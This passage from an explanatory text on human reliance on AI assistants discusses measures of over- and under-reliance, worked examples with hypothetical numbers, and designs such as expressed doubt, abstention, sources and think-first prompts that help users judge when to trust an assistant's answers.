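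In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students without feedback switched to a disagreeing advisor's answer 81 per cent of the time when the advisor was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. Each question had only two possible answers, so their relative AI reliance was 81 per cent and their relative self-reliance was 52 per cent. People who switched at random would have scores that add up to 100. The students' scores add up to 133, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

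Ziyang Guo and colleagues (2024) separate two reasons why people do worse than they could with an AI's advice. They may follow the AI too often or too seldom, or they may follow it about the right number of times but on the wrong occasions. Suppose a user and her assistant disagree on a hundred questions. The assistant is right on 74 of them, and a perfectly careful reader could tell which ones from the information on the screen. The user follows the assistant on 60 questions, and it is right on 48 of them. She overrules it on the other 40 and is right on 14, so she gets 62 right answers in total.

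If the user had still followed the assistant only 60 times but had chosen the best 60, she would have got 86 right. She therefore lost 14 answers by following it too rarely and another 24 by choosing the wrong occasions. She would have got 74 right, 12 more than she did, if she had followed it every time. Telling her that the assistant is usually right would help her follow it more often, but only better information about individual answers would help her choose when to follow it.

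Both measures need a known right answer, and Schemmer's also needs an honest first opinion. People often misjudge how well they are doing with AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 246 people solved logic problems with a language model's help. They scored about 3 points higher than a comparison group but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points on average. Asking users whether they rely on an assistant sensibly would therefore reveal little.

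### Designs that help

Selective expressions of doubt can help a user separate good answers from bad ones, which a general warning under every answer can't do. Suppose that 13 of every 100 answers are wrong, and that an assistant expresses doubt about 15 of the 100, including 8 of the wrong ones. The 85 confident answers are then right 94 per cent of the time, and the doubtful ones less than half the time. If a mistake costs $20 and a check costs $5, no answer would be worth checking without the expressions of doubt. With them, it is worth checking the 15 doubtful answers, which costs $75 and prevents losses of $160.

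People do respond when an AI expresses doubt. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and answers from an imaginary AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly themselves. The effect was weaker when the doubt was impersonal, as in "it's not clear, but". Confident wording carries a risk too. In one of the experiments that Koch reviews, people became more confident in their own judgments when an AI sounded confident, and this lasted after the AI was gone.

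Declining to answer goes further, because the user can't follow a guess that the assistant hasn't made. In the test, Claude Opus 5.5 gave about 17 wrong answers per hundred questions. If its hallucination rate had been 11 per cent, like Carbon's, with no loss of right answers, it would have given about 4, and the chance that an answer it gave was right would have risen from 79 to 94 per cent. In practice, a more cautious model would probably hold back some right answers too. Current models also differ greatly in how readily they abstain. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most knowledgeable models, a hallucination rate of 59 per cent.

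Sources help some users catch mistakes. In an experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on an assistant's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. When the answers came with sources, people relied less on the wrong ones. They also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, so an explanation can help a reader who looks for inconsistencies.

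Another approach is to make people think before they see the answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several such designs, including one in which people had to decide for themselves first. These designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least, so a company that competes for users has little reason to adopt them. Users can do this themselves by writing down what they think before they ask.

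How an assistant helps also affects whether its users can judge its answers later. Koch describes a field experiment in which nearly a thousand school students practised mathematics with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Students with the ordinary version did 48 per cent better during practice than those without an assistant, but 17 per cent worse when both groups later worked without one. Students with a version designed to protect learning did 127 per cent better during practice and largely avoided the later loss. Relying on the ordinary version may therefore make students less able to notice when it is wrong.

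### The cost of too little reliance

Checking every answer can cost more than the mistakes it prevents, but advice about AI tends to recommend checking without counting that cost. Suppose again that an assistant is right 87 per cent of the time, a mistake costs 20, and a check costs 5. Someone who checks a hundred such answers spends 500 to prevent 13 mistakes that would have cost 260. She may also run out of patience and skip a check that matters.

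Rejecting an assistant's answers can also lead to mistakes. A user who is right 70 per cent of the time on her own and refuses to consult an assistant that is right 87 per cent of the time makes 17 more mistakes per hundred questions than she would by accepting its answers. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They forgave the person's mistakes more easily. In a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, which Koch also reviews, those who overestimated their own ability also tended to dismiss advice they should have taken.

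Some of this loss goes unnoticed because nobody knows what the assistant would have said. The mother whose son saw seventeen doctors got a useful diagnosis from ChatGPT because she asked. She didn't have to believe the answer for it to help, since a doctor can investigate a possible diagnosis. When an answer is easy to test and could bring a large gain, it can be worth pursuing even if it is probably wrong. If the burden of following up a suggestion is 5 and the benefit of finding the right diagnosis is 1,000 on the same scale, a 1 per cent chance of success justifies the effort, because the expected benefit is 10.

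The woman with the two medicines can use the same reasoning to decide how much of the assistant's advice to check. She should ring the pharmacist before taking the tablets together. If she also asks the assistant what "hypertension" on the box means, she can accept the answer, because a wrong definition would do her almost no harm. If she asks whether she can swallow the tablet with orange juice instead of water, she should check that answer with the pharmacist too, because fruit juice affects how the body absorbs some medicines and the question will add only a few seconds to her call.
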